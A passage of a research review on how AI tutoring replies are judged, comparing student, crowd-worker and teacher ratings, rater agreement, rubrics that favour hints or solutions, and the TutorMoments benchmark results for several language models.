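The educators ranked hints about two places higher if the hints included a comment on the student's code beyond what to change. Only 14 hints lacked such a comment, and 13 of those gave the fix. The educators may therefore have disliked hints that only gave the fix, but accepted a fix that came with some guidance. In the survey afterwards, 10 of 35 educators wrote that hints should help students work independently and not hinder them, for example by giving the exact solution. Their rankings suggest that they applied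 this principle less strictly than it sounds.

### Students who had asked for the hint

A student who is stuck can object to a hint for reasons that an observer can't see. In *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025) offered GPT-4 hints to students in an online master's course that taught Python. Thirty-four students used them and marked 139 hints as helpful or unhelpful. After the course, two experienced Python teachers jointly rated the same hints. They called a hint high quality only if it was correct, informative, easy to understand and not so detailed that it left the student nothing to work out.

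| | Teachers: high quality | Teachers: low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Students: helpful | 68 | 11 |
| Students: unhelpful | 37 | 23 |

Students and teachers agreed on 65% of the hints. Given how many good ratings each group gave, they would have agreed on about 53% by chance, so the teachers' ratings only weakly predicted the students'.

The largest disagreement was over the 37 hints that teachers approved of and students found unhelpful. Phung and colleagues attributed only 10 of these cases to students wanting more detailed help, even though they had told GPT-4 to be as Socratic as possible and not to give any code. In eight others, the hint did not address the student's concern. For example, one student was wondering how to combine several sheets of data but got a question about whether the file path was right. The researchers could not find a reason for 11 cases.

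The students also showed little sign of favouring hints that gave too much away. Most of the 11 hints that they liked and the teachers didn't were partly wrong rather than too revealing. However, GPT-4 wrote only hints, so it is unknown how the students would have rated a full solution. The students also differed from the teachers in three ways at once: they had less teaching experience, needed the help themselves and answered a looser question.

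The teachers' ratings are also an imperfect standard. In a later study by the same group, *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026), students could ask a human instructor for feedback when the AI's hint was inadequate. The study found that the instructors' feedback was wrong or insufficient about half the time.

### Crowd workers

There is less evidence about generalist raters, partly because researchers often give them tasks other than judging the teaching. For example, when Jurenka and colleagues collected ratings of single tutor messages, the generalists flagged gibberish, toxic content and off-topic remarks, while pedagogy experts judged the teaching.

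*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) describes a model trained to choose among six kinds of help, including hints, worked examples and explanations. To check the quality of replies written with these strategies, the researchers recruited English-fluent crowd workers on Prolific and gave them definitions and practice examples. Three workers rated each of 20 replies to school maths problems, judging which strategy the tutor had used, whether the maths was right and whether the reply disclosed the correct final answer.

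The annotators agreed with a language model on whether each of the 20 replies disclosed the answer. But none of the replies did, so someone who ticked "no" every time without reading would have agreed just as often. Krippendorff's alpha is undefined here, because the formula divides by the expected disagreement, which is zero when every label is the same. The annotators showed that they rarely raise false alarms, but not that they would catch a real disclosure. Including a few replies that gave the solution among the 20 would have tested this.

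The question was also an easy version of the task because it covered only the final answer. A reply could include every step except the last and still pass. Ambati and colleagues did not ask whether giving the answer made a reply worse, so their study provides no evidence on whether crowd workers would mind.

Crowd workers may give poor ratings for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of teaching. In *PATS*, Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) hired educators through Prolific to compare 200 conversations between AI tutors and simulated students. Agreement was low, with a kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) below 0.2, and only 42% of the workers passed the attention checks. The researchers then recruited four teachers through professional channels and asked them about five specific qualities, such as empathy and engagement. Because the Prolific workers were also educators,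 a study that compares ordinary crowd workers with hand-picked teachers could easily mistake a difference in attention for a difference in expertise.

### Do learners want the answer?

Student preferences vary by survey, from most wanting direct help to almost none wanting the answer. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 students and 50 educators about AI help with programming. Among the students, 68% preferred direct responses, compared with only 38% of the educators. The rest preferred indirect help such as hints and plans. The 30-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance with samples of this size, but over 30% of each group disagreed with their own group's majority.

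When students rated types of request by how much they would learn, they put asking for code at the bottom, as the educators did. They seem to have distinguished help that lets them make progress from help that teaches them. Both groups also rated Socratic questions among the least helpful kinds of indirect support, so preferring hints does not necessarily mean preferring Socratic questions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, found a very different preference among 330 secondary school students in China. When asked what a tutor should do if they were stuck on a maths problem, 65.6% chose hints and only 3.0% chose the correct answer. In written responses, more than half said an AI tutor should never give the answer directly.

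The surveys' wording probably explains part of the contrast. In one survey, most students chose "Give me some hints so I can continue thinking", which sounds more admirable than being handed the answer. Ma and colleagues asked about direct responses in general, which could include an explanation with the answer. Neither survey showed students two actual replies to compare.

Teachers passed on the invitations to the Chinese survey, so some students may have given the answers they thought a teacher would like, even though the survey was anonymous. The researchers also invited grade 12 students, who perhaps had the most reason to want a quick answer, but hardly any took part because of their exams.

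The learners in *Towards SocratiCode* (Lucas, Bihani and colleagues, 2026) were under even less pressure. Two high-school students with no programming experience spent four weeks learning Python from an AI tutor, and the researchers revised the tutor's instructions in response to the students' feedback. Early on, the students asked for more guided hints instead of full solutions. One suggested letting the user try several times and giving a small hint on request. By the end, the tutor waited for the learner's reply and gave hints before solutions.

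These requests are evidence that beginners can want hints. But both students were summer interns on the research team, and they could also ask a teaching assistant and a computer science faculty member for help. The paper mentions no grade that depended on the exercises. Two volunteers in that position can't represent students in a class with homework due the next morning.

In *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026) interviewed a teacher and four students who were preparing for the Zhongkao, China's senior high school entrance exam. They found that students with heavy homework resisted Socratic dialogue if they couldn't skip it. One student, whom the paper calls Chloe, said of studying a problem deeply, "When time is tight, I do not have the mental space." She wanted the answer, the approach and a detailed explanation.

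Feng and colleagues also found that students used answers to check their own work, which need not cut their thinking short. If the student who wrote x = 10 learns only that the answer is 4, they still have to find the mistake. A rater who saw the transcript might mark the tutor down for disclosing the answer without realising why the student wanted it.

Students can judge the same kind of tutor differently. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reviewed their chat logs. Eight of those commenting on the AI tutor appreciated solving problems on their own, while four described its feedback as repetitive, vague or short on detail. A few praised tutors that revealed an answer and then asked follow-up questions. A rater who must choose between a hint and a solution cannot express that preference.

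Deadlines and grades may well explain why some learners ask for hints and others for answers. This is only a plausible reading so far, because the studies also differ in subject, country and wording, and none varied the deadline while keeping the students and problems the same.

### A study that would separate the explanations

To test the effect of expertise alone, researchers could write two replies to each of 20 student mistakes, one giving a hint and the other the full solution, matched for accuracy, length and tone. Experienced maths teachers and generalists who had passed the same algebra test would then compare each pair. Both groups would come from the same platform, receive the same pay and attention checks, see the same information about the student, and answer the same single question, such as "Which reply shows better tutoring?"

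If the share of hints that each rater chose had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, a study with about 50 raters in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the groups' averages. The standard deviation is a guess, which a pilot study could replace with an estimate from data. A study of this size is feasible, since Google recruited far more educators for each of its later evaluations.

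After the raters had made all their choices, the researchers would ask them whether each reply gave away the answer. Asking earlier would alert raters to what the study was about. The set should include borderline cases, such as the question about subtracting 6 from both sides. If the generalists chose more solutions than the teachers and also missed more disclosures, they may have chosen those replies because they didn't notice the answer was given away. If they recognised disclosures as well as the teachers did and still chose more solutions, they minded disclosure less.

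Researchers would need a separate experiment to study learners. They could randomly assign students to work on problems due in ten minutes or to prepare for a test the following week, then let them choose between a hint and a full solution whenever they got stuck. Asking students to rate the tutor after the session and again after the test would show whether they still preferred the help they had chosen.

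## Panels of teachers: who is recruited and how far they agree

Researchers often recruit teachers to rate a tutor through the same websites used to recruit crowd workers, and add a filter. Some filters require teachers with a degree, while others accept any teaching experience, and the site may not verify either. Researchers may call everyone who passes these filters an expert, but members of the same panel often disagree about the same reply.

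### Who gets recruited

*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set one of the loosest requirements for raters. The researchers hired 35 people on Prolific who were fluent in English and reported some teaching experience. Prolific does not verify such reports, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the 35 may not have been educators. *SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used Prolific, but sought high school teachers with at least a bachelor's degree. Jurenka and colleagues asked for "general pedagogical expertise" for some of their rating tasks but did not define it when describing recruitment.

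Other panels are made up of people who have studied teaching or worked as tutors but may not have taught a class. *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used two volunteers who were taking graduate degrees in education. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), the eight experts who rated replies were four undergraduates and four PhD students, with an average of 35 months' experience tutoring maths. Tutoring experience may be a better qualification than it seems, since a classroom teacher may have done little one-to-one tutoring.

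| Panel | Requirement | Pay | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 35 people | Some teaching experience | £9 for 45 to 60 minutes | Which of two tutors was better on each of four qualities |
| Rooein and colleagues, first panel, 120 people | Teacher with a degree | £9 an hour | "Which dialog provides a better learning experience overall?" |
| Rooein and colleagues, second panel, 4 people | Teachers hired by email | $80 an hour | Which of two tutors was better on each of five qualities |
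| Xu and colleagues, 96 people | High school teacher with a degree | $16 an hour | "Which response teaches the student better?" |
| Jurenka and colleagues, about 60 people per tutor | "General pedagogical expertise" | Not stated | Whether each message should make, and did make, nine teaching moves |
| Li and colleagues, 2 people | Graduate student in education | Unpaid | A score of 0 to 2 on each of five levels of a rubric |

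The four teachers hired by email cost six or seven times as much per hour as the Prolific teachers in the same project. Of the four email recruits, one had taught for two years at most, two for three to five years, and one for at least eleven. The tutor they judged was helping a third-grade pupil describe pictures and stories, but only one of them taught elementary school.

Cost also limits panel size. Jurenka and colleagues say that recruiting pedagogy experts is slow and expensive, and that earlier evaluations of AI tutors typically used fewer than ten experts or had their own authors do the rating. Li and colleagues had no budget to pay their experts.

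### What the teachers preferred

The 96 high school teachers showed the most one-sided preference. Xu and colleagues had trained a small language model to tutor simulated students, each of whom responded only to a preferred kind of help. They then took 80 real maths conversations and made four versions of each by adding a request to the student's last message, such as for the steps of a plan or for two approaches to compare. The trained tutor and the same model before training each replied to every version, giving 320 pairs of replies. Three teachers judged each pair, choosing the trained tutor 728 times and the untrained one 187 times, with 45 ties.

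This is good evidence that teachers like a tutor that does what the student asks, but weak evidence about whether they prefer hints to solutions. In a published example, the student asks for a couple of ways to find two constants in a tangent function. The untrained model goes straight to the values, while the trained one outlines two approaches and suggests starting with the first. A teacher could prefer the trained model's reply because it respects the request or because it leaves some of the work to the student. The teachers' written explanations most often mentioned guidance that fitted the request.

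In the blind study, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues showed 35 annotators excerpts from 210 pairs of conversations about school maths problems, without saying that a language model had written any of the text. In each pair, one tutor was a person and the other was an AI system that ran GPT-4 within fixed rules that stopped it from giving wrong feedback. The conversations with human tutors came from *MathDial* (2023), a collection in which people tutored a simulated student. Like the annotators, these tutors were Prolific workers who reported teaching experience.

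Five annotators judged each pair. Counting ties as half a vote each, the AI tutor received about 57% of the votes for empathy, 56% for scaffolding, 56% for conciseness and 53% for engagement, though its lead on engagement could be due to chance. These margins are modest and describe only the opening of each lesson, because the researchers cut every conversation to five turns to save the annotators time. The human tutors in *MathDial* gave answers away more often as a conversation went on and the student got stuck. In the full versions of 45 of the conversations, they gave away answers in 40 messages, while the AI tutor never did. The cut therefore probably removed many of the moments when the two tutors differed most in giving answers away.

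The human tutors had labelled their own messages by purpose, so Pal Chowdhury and colleagues could count how many in each excerpt were meant as scaffolding. Oddly, the AI's share of the scaffolding vote was larger when the tutor had sent three such messages (63%) than when the tutor had sent one (about 52%). Perhaps the human tutors scaffolded clumsily, or perhaps the annotators had a different idea of what scaffolding is, even though they had met the same recruitment requirement as the tutors.

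Another possibility is that the annotators weren't judging scaffolding separately from the other three qualities. One annotator's verdicts on the four qualities matched each other more closely than different annotators' verdicts on the same quality did. Annotators who liked a tutor seem to have judged it favorably on all four, so their verdicts may be closer to a general impression of the tutor than to four separate judgments.

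Rooein and colleagues recruited two panels of teachers to compare PATS, their system that chooses a teaching strategy to suit the student's personality, with a plainly prompted tutor. Both panels preferred PATS. The 120 Prolific teachers preferred it in 54.7% of comparisons. The four teachers hired by email preferred it on all five qualities, choosing it in 75% of pairs for how proactive the tutor was and in at least 60% for each of the others.

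The second panel's larger margins don't show that better-paid teachers noticed differences the others missed. Each margin is based on only 20 pairs, so 75% means 15 pairs, with a margin of error of about 19 points. The questions also differed, and it's unclear which question the first panel answered. The screen asked about the learning experience overall, but the instructions told the teachers to pick the tutor that adapted better to the student's personality. The instructions also said that the researchers had designed some of the tutors to do this, which revealed the answer they hoped for.

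Inattention may also have shrunk the first panel's margin. Only 42% passed the attention check, a message inside a conversation that told the reader which option to pick. A teacher who missed the message and chose at random would pass half the time, so 42% is roughly what we would expect if hardly anyone had read it. Rooein and colleagues dropped the teachers who failed, but many of those who remained may have guessed right.

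### Agreement varies with the question

The PATS teachers on Prolific had a kappa of 0.14 for one comparison and 0.16 for the other. In the blind study, kappa ranged from 0.11 for conciseness to 0.25 for empathy. Jurenka and colleagues obtained overall alphas that were a little higher, at 0.359 for LearnLM-Tutor and 0.325 for Gemini 1.0, but agreement differed greatly between qualities.

| Quality of the tutor's message | Alpha, LearnLM-Tutor | Alpha, Gemini 1.0 |
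|---|---|---|
| Promotes engagement | 0.663 | 0.554 |
| Explains concepts | 0.657 | 0.655 |
| Identifies successes | 0.434 | 0.467 |
| Guides the student to an answer | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| Speaks encouragingly | 0.300 | 0.244 |
| Identifies mistakes | 0.278 | 0.231 |
| Inspires interest | 0.066 | −0.006 |
| Identifies the student's goal | 0.031 | −0.009 |
| Monitors motivation | 0.023 | −0.038 |

Raters agreed most about what was visible in a message, such as whether it gave the student something to do. They agreed hardly at all about whether a tutor attended to the student's goal or motivation. Raters also judged whether each move was called for, so two teachers could read a message the same way and still disagree about whether the tutor should have asked about goals at that point.

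Guiding the student to an answer "with appropriate steps" is the quality closest to the choice between reply A and reply B. Its alpha was about 0.32 for both tutors. Raters agreed somewhat on what good guidance looks like, but not enough for one rater's verdict to reliably predict another's.

Alpha can also be low even when raters agree often. Suppose two raters each say "yes" to 94% of messages. They would agree on about 89% by chance, so if they agree on 92%, alpha is only about 0.29. For this reason, *The learner who does not learn* (2026), which reports educators' ratings of another AI tutor, gives the share of high ratings beside each alpha. LearnLM-Tutor's raters may also have agreed often despite a low alpha, since its average score for pedagogy was 0.94. But that score was calculated after the raters' votes had been combined, so the individual votes may have been less one-sided.

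Far higher agreement is possible. Two education students recruited by Li and colleagues scored 600 replies from a simulated teaching assistant for online course forums. Their intraclass correlation was 0.81 after 80 replies and 0.78 at the end. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters, so it can't be compared directly with alpha or kappa. The students differed by more than one point on 1.8% of items and settled these in discussion with one of the researchers. They differed by exactly one point on another 11.2%, which the three of them divided up and reviewed. By their scores, showing the assistant other students' posts made its teaching worse, and 59.7% of replies lost a point or two on deepening students' understanding of the subject.

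Several choices helped the pair to agree. A researcher trained them on 20 sample replies, and the team clarified the rubric's wording after the pair discussed their disagreements. The team had also picked a language model whose teaching would vary in quality, and large differences in quality make good replies easier to tell from bad ones. Training had a similar result in *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025), where two experienced maths tutors practised together until they agreed well enough, then reached a kappa of 0.72 on AI-written lessons.

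If researchers keep training raters until they agree, high agreement shows that the training worked. Teachers who missed the training might still give different scores, and the trained raters could be consistently wrong about what helps students. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) argues more broadly that research on educational AI relies too heavily on agreement between raters to show that their labels are right.

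### What three votes can recover

Jurenka and colleagues handled disagreement by taking the answer that most raters gave. They used only messages rated by at least three people, which excluded about 43% of LearnLM-Tutor's messages and 40% of Gemini's.

How well this works depends on what the raters disagree about. Suppose first that every question has a right answer, that "yes" and "no" are right equally often, and that each rater independently gets it right with probability q. Alpha is then (2q − 1)², and a majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Three values of alpha close to those in the table above give these results:

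| Alpha | One rater is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.32 | 78% | 88% |
| 0.03 | 59% | 63% |

Voting works well for ratings of engagement and fairly well for ratings of guidance. It barely helps with ratings of the student's goal, which would need more than 50 raters per message to be right 90% of the time. Given enough messages, even these poor labels could show which of two tutors is better on average, although a real difference of 20 percentage points would appear as about 5. They would be much less useful for training a model, because training relies on the individual labels.

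Voting cannot correct a mistake that the raters share. In the blind study, the AI tutor sometimes ignored the student's first attempt and started the problem again because no part of the attempt matched a stored solution. In these cases, annotators marked it down for engagement and preferred the human tutor. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect they did so because they couldn't see the attempt and didn't know why the tutor was starting over. If so, adding more annotators would not have helped, since they would have seen the same excerpt.

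If there is no right answer, and 60% of teachers prefer reply B while 40% prefer reply A, a panel of three will choose B about 65% of the time and a panel of 51 about 93% of the time. The larger panel identifies the majority preference more reliably, but its majority verdict makes teachers look nearly unanimous when they are divided. Keeping the individual votes avoids this. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues did so by adding up the five votes on each pair instead of declaring a winner.

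The SHERPA results show how much disagreement a majority vote can hide. The trained tutor won 76% of the individual judgments but 270 of the 320 pairs, or 84%. The untrained tutor won 34 pairs, and 16 had no winner. If every teacher had a 76% chance of choosing the trained tutor, whatever the pair contained, we would expect about 273 wins for the trained tutor, 32 for the untrained tutor and 15 pairs with no winner. The teachers clearly agreed that the trained tutor was better overall, but the counts are little evidence that they agreed on which pairs were exceptions, though they don't rule out modest agreement, which would produce similar counts. A reward model might therefore learn very little from the 34 pairs that the untrained tutor won.

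### Careless raters or several good replies

Two common explanations for low agreement are that raters are careless or confused, which makes their disagreements noise, and that they have good reasons to prefer different replies. For the Prolific teachers who judged PATS, carelessness is the more obvious explanation.

Careless rating is a poor explanation for the near-zero agreement in the LearnLM-Tutor study. The panel whose alpha was 0.03 on identifying the student's goal had an alpha of 0.66 on explaining concepts, and raters who weren't reading would have had low agreement on both. The ranking of the qualities was also much the same for Gemini. The raters must have disagreed because of something in the questions themselves. They could have had different opinions about teaching, but the wording could also have been vague, since two teachers who would handle the student in the same way may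 interpret "monitors the student's motivational state" differently.

*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes a disagreement that looks more like a difference of opinion. A student has made a mistake about the speed needed to finish a trip on time. One reply asks whether driving at 60 mph for the whole trip would meet the time limit. The other points out that only one hour remains after the first 30 minutes and relates this to the speed required. Three annotators preferred the question and one preferred the more direct reply, but all four may have read the exchange correctly. The question leaves more for the student to work out, while the direct reply deals with the mistake faster. A tutor might reasonably use either, depending on how confused the student was.

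One way to separate the explanations is to ask raters to reconsider their scores. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), English teachers rated AI comments on students' essays and often disagreed. When the researchers revisited some of these cases, each rater confirmed the original score and gave a reason for it. This evidence is only suggestive, because people tend to defend what they have already said.

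In SHERPA, each of the 96 teachers judged ten pairs, and 87 of them chose the trained tutor more often than the untrained one. The other nine did not. If all the teachers had been equally likely to choose the trained tutor, only about three would be expected to fall in that group by chance. Some of the nine may have had different preferences, and a minority of the teachers' comments objected that the trained tutor's explanations could be overwhelming. Others may have clicked at random, which would look the same in the totals.

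Showing teachers some of the same pairs a week later would help distinguish stable preferences from noise. A teacher who chooses the direct reply both times, while colleagues choose the question both times, has a stable preference, but one whose second choice can't be predicted from the first is adding noise. Developers could reduce the noise with better pay, stricter attention checks or more votes per pair. For stable differences, they would need to tell raters more about the student, since teachers may be guessing differently about what the student needs. If teachers still disagreed, developers would have to decide whose idea of good tutoring to train the model on.

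## What a written pedagogy rubric changes

Teachers who disagree about whether a student needs a question or a direct explanation may still give the same score if they follow the same pedagogy rubric. Whoever writes the rubric can decide in advance whether a hint or a solution is better, and then the raters' own knowledge of teaching has little effect on the scores. This can make ratings more consistent, but a mistake in the rubric will affect all of them.

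### Instructions that pick the winner

Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors with Large Language Model Tutors*, had teachers score replies to students who had made a mistake in a maths word problem. The teachers answered three yes-or-no questions: whether each reply pointed out the root cause of the mistake, was factually correct, and gave the student actionable steps. Their instructions for the last question included "Answer 'No' if the Teacher simply just reveals the full reference solution."

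Teachers had to answer "No" for reply A, which works the equation through to x = 4, even if they thought a particular student would learn most from it. Reply B, which asks how to undo the +6, would pass on this question but fail on the first, where teachers had to answer "No" if a reply didn't point out the mistake directly. The instructions favour something in between, such as "You added 6 to 14, but you needed to subtract it. Try that step again." This reply (reply C) names the mistake and leaves the correction to the student.

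The teachers scored replies in 40 conversations. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received a written description of the student's error, the teachers called 18 of its replies (45%) actionable. When it received a step-by-step comparison of the student's solution with a correct one, they called 11 (27.5%) actionable, although the two sets of replies pointed out the root cause equally often. In a published example, the reply based on the description asks the student to recalculate, while the reply based on the comparison works the whole problem and gives the answer. The rubric's line about revealing the solution may explain much of the difference, but with 40 replies in each set, the difference could also be chance.

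MRBench is harder to characterise. Zhang and colleagues point out that it penalises tutors for revealing the answer. But in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) analysed 2,444 replies from its data by adding up four items that don't cover this: whether the reply identifies the mistake, locates it, gives explanatory guidance and tells the student what to do next. A "yes" earns two points and "to some extent" earns one. Reply A would lose points for ignoring the mistake and leaving the student nothing to do, but could gain some for its explanation. Two research groups using data from the same benchmark could therefore reach different views of a tutor that gives solutions.

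On these four items, expert tutors' replies tended to score above the other replies to the same student, while novice tutors' replies scored well below the others. Replies also tended to score higher if they pressed the student on accuracy or reasoning, and lower if they were more polite. The experts and novices here wrote the replies, and the study doesn't compare how well the two groups apply the rubric.

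The strictest wording comes from Jurenka and colleagues, who used Google's PaLM 2 language model to critique their tutor's replies automatically. They told it that a tutor must never give away the answer in full, and that "even confirming that the student is correct counts as giving away the answer". If the student in the algebra example corrected x = 10 to x = 4 and asked whether that was right, a tutor that said yes would fail.

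The rule on revealing answers conflicts with another of the team's rules. In an example from the prompt for a critic that checks whether tutors keep students active, a student reasons that 91 isn't prime because it is 7 × 13. The tutor says this is exactly right and asks about 101. The team marks this reply as a pass, but it would fail under the rule on revealing answers.

Scores from automatic critics mainly guided the development of LearnLM-Tutor from M0 to M4, and people evaluated the tutor at the end of each training phase. The test of whether the tutor revealed answers was one of several and used only 32 prompts, so its influence on the final tutor is unknown. Still, a line in a critic's instructions could push a tutor towards giving hints without anyone rating its replies.

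A rubric can also favour replies that give the solution. Frens, Walker and Hsieh (2018), in *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A*, wrote criteria for answers on Brainly, a website where students post homework questions for other users to answer. One criterion includes the line "Accurately states the correct answer", which replies B and C don't do. Another rewards explaining the strategy, so the ideal answer is a worked solution that teaches the method. Frens and colleagues drew their criteria from classroom research into how students help each other, so a rubric that favours solutions can also be based on research on learning.

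Applied literally to the algebra example, the different instructions give these results:

| Criterion | Reply A: full solution | Reply B: question about the +6 | Reply C: names the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daheim and colleagues: points out the root cause | No | No | Yes |
| Daheim and colleagues: gives actionable steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jurenka and colleagues, automatic critic: doesn't give away the answer | No | Yes | Yes |
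| Frens and colleagues: states the correct answer | Yes | No | No |

A rater needs some algebra to apply these criteria, but hardly any knowledge of teaching.

### LearnLM's opposed items

Jurenka and colleagues gave their human raters more room for judgment. For each teaching move, the pedagogy experts who scored single messages judged whether the tutor should make it at that point and whether it did.

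The first question draws on the rater's expertise. An expert might decide that a student who has never come across the idea of undoing an operation needs an explanation and isn't ready for guiding questions. The expert would then not mark Reply A down for failing to guide the student. In the final analysis, guidance counted in only 175 of LearnLM-Tutor's messages, and pointing out mistakes in 24.

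The method is better at catching missing help than excessive help. Suppose the student has solved twenty of these equations and only made a slip on this one. An expert could decide that no explanation is needed, and the second question would then not come up for that item. Reply A might lose marks elsewhere, for example for not keeping the student active, but it would not lose any for the unnecessary explanation.

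For whole conversations, the experts rated their agreement with 27 statements on a five-point scale. One was "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly," and another was that the tutor doesn't ask too many questions, "unproductively withholding information". The team describes these two items as naturally opposed. To do well on both, a tutor must judge when to stop asking questions and start giving answers. Raters have to decide for themselves what counts as "too quickly" or "unproductively".

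After users complained about needless questions, the team steered later versions away from them, and the two items helped show the effect. Experts rated M4, the later version, worse than M2 at not giving answers away too quickly but better at not asking too many questions. The improvement on questions was significant according to the main text, but M4's gains fell short of statistical significance according to the appendix, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

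If the rubric had included only the item about giving answers away, the team's deliberate change would have looked like a decline in teaching quality. If the team had averaged the two items, it might have seen no change. The team couldn't determine from the rubric how far to favor one over the other, and in this case it decided based on users' complaints.

### How TutorMoments works

Zhang and colleagues object that LearnLM's rubric items don't define when an answer comes too quickly or when withholding one is unproductive. For TutorMoments, they had teachers decide what each moment in a lesson called for before any model replied. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a preview of TutorMoments in August 2026 with partners that included researchers at Stanford and MIT.

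The preview contains 462 transcripts of online tutoring sessions averaging 54 minutes. The 198 students were in grades 2 to 7 in the United States, and their 173 tutors were trained volunteers or college students. Zhang and colleagues found their 27 maths teachers through personal contacts, gave them a screening task and 30 minutes of training, and paid them $35 to $45 an hour. Thirteen of the teachers had taught for more than ten years according to the list of their backgrounds, but the main text gives 14.

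The teachers looked for moments where the tutor tried, or should have tried, either to make a problem more accessible or to push for rigour. Rigour here means harder thinking, such as explaining a correct answer, finding one's own error or working without help. After one teacher marked a moment, several others independently described the situation, the tutor's action and the result in their own words. They covered 1,536 moments in 122 transcripts, averaging 3.5 teachers per moment.

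Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, then converted the descriptions of each situation into labels. One of the researchers checked 200 of the labels and found 96% correct. The researchers took the majority label as what each moment called for and excluded ties, which left 738 support moments and 260 rigour moments. The test omits the other 538 moments, more than a third of the total, so it probably over-represents moments on which teachers agreed more easily.

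Even so, the teachers often disagreed. When more than one of them had commented on whether a moment was right for support, they were unanimous 68% of the time, compared with 63% for rigour. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. If three teachers each said "yes" to 87% of moments without reading them, they would be unanimous about 66% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think some of the disagreement reflects real differences in professional judgment, and some arose because teachers had different points in the conversation in mind.

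In the test, each model tutors for three turns from the decision point, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays the student in the two turns between. Claude sees the whole original transcript, which helps it keep making the real student's mistakes. In trial runs the simulated students still learned unnaturally well, so the scores cover only what the tutor does.

Seven models each took over the tutoring at 520 moments, half calling for support and half for rigour, under two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The other, which Zhang and colleagues call "evaluation-aware", explained the trade-off between support and rigour and described over-scaffolding as "the single most common tutoring failure".

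Each model received three scores. Appropriate support is the share of support moments where the model gave support without over-scaffolding. Appropriate rigour is the share of rigour moments where the model pushed for rigour without over-scaffolding. The third score is the share of all 520 moments where the model avoided over-scaffolding. Each table cell shows the score under the plain prompt first, then the score under the evaluation-aware prompt.

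| Tutor | Appropriate support | Appropriate rigour | Avoids over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% / 86% | 21% / 83% | 46% / 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% / 83% | 8% / 79% | 44% / 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% / 90% | 22% / 71% | 55% / 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% / 88% | 16% / 65% | 60% / 82% |
| GPT 5.5 | 27% / 77% | 5% / 53% | 17% / 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% / 71% | 9% / 49% | 38% / 62% |
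| GPT 5.4 mini | 18% / 74% | 2% / 40% | 19% / 60% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

### What the scores mean

The evaluation-aware prompt, a page of written guidance, raised appropriate rigour from 12% to 63%, averaged over the seven models, without any retraining or new preference data. But the prompt also describes what the benchmark rewards, so some of the improvement shows only that models can follow a rubric they are given.

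The human tutors scored about as low as the models did with the plain prompt. In *TutorMoments* (2026), its announcement of the preview, Ai2 cautions against concluding that AI tutors outperform human teachers. The annotators were looking for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the test includes an unusually large share of the human tutors' mistakes.

With the evaluation-aware prompt, the models' replies were also rigorous in a rather narrow way. Most models asked students to justify their answers roughly three to five times as often as the human tutors did. The human tutors used a wider range of tutoring moves and were much more likely to let the student work alone.

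The scoring rules could also give full marks to a tutor that doesn't adapt to the student. A tutor loses no marks for pushing for rigour at a support moment if it also gives support, or for giving support at a rigour moment if it also pushes for rigour. A tutor that always gives a small hint in its first turn and asks for an explanation in its third could therefore get full marks on all three scores, as long as it never over-scaffolds.

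Zhang and colleagues therefore added a measure of how much a tutor's moves differ between the two kinds of moment. If P(i) is the share of its moves that are of type i at support moments, and Q(i) is the share at rigour moments, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

The sum runs over all types of move, such as hints, explanations and requests for justification. The result is zero if the tutor uses the same mix of moves at both kinds of moment, and it grows as the two mixes diverge. It was 0.179 for the human tutors.

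Claude Sonnet 4.6's divergence rose from 0.143 with the plain prompt to 0.310 with the evaluation-aware one, so the model did adapt more. Claude Opus 4.8's divergence barely changed, from 0.173 to 0.181, even though its score for appropriate rigour quadrupled. Opus seems to have pushed for rigour far more often without becoming much more selective about when to do so, which the table alone does not show.

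The scores also depend on an automatic judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which is one of the tutors in the test. Zhang and colleagues compared its labels for human tutors' moves with labels drawn from the teachers' descriptions. The judge detected 90% of the cases of support but only 55% of the pushes for rigour, so some of the low rigour scores may be too low.

### The charge against other benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues argue that other benchmarks favour one side of the assistance dilemma. Their criticism is more serious than the choice between reply A and reply B suggests, because their categories count both explanations and guiding questions as scaffolding. Telling the student to put 10 back into the equation and check it would count as rigour. For the student who merely slipped, both replies may offer too much scaffolding, and a benchmark that always ranks reply B above reply A would then only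 be choosing the one that offers less.

*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) warns that withholding help can lead frustrated students to look for a way around the tutor. A rater who checks only whether a single reply gives away the answer won't see a student give up later in the conversation.

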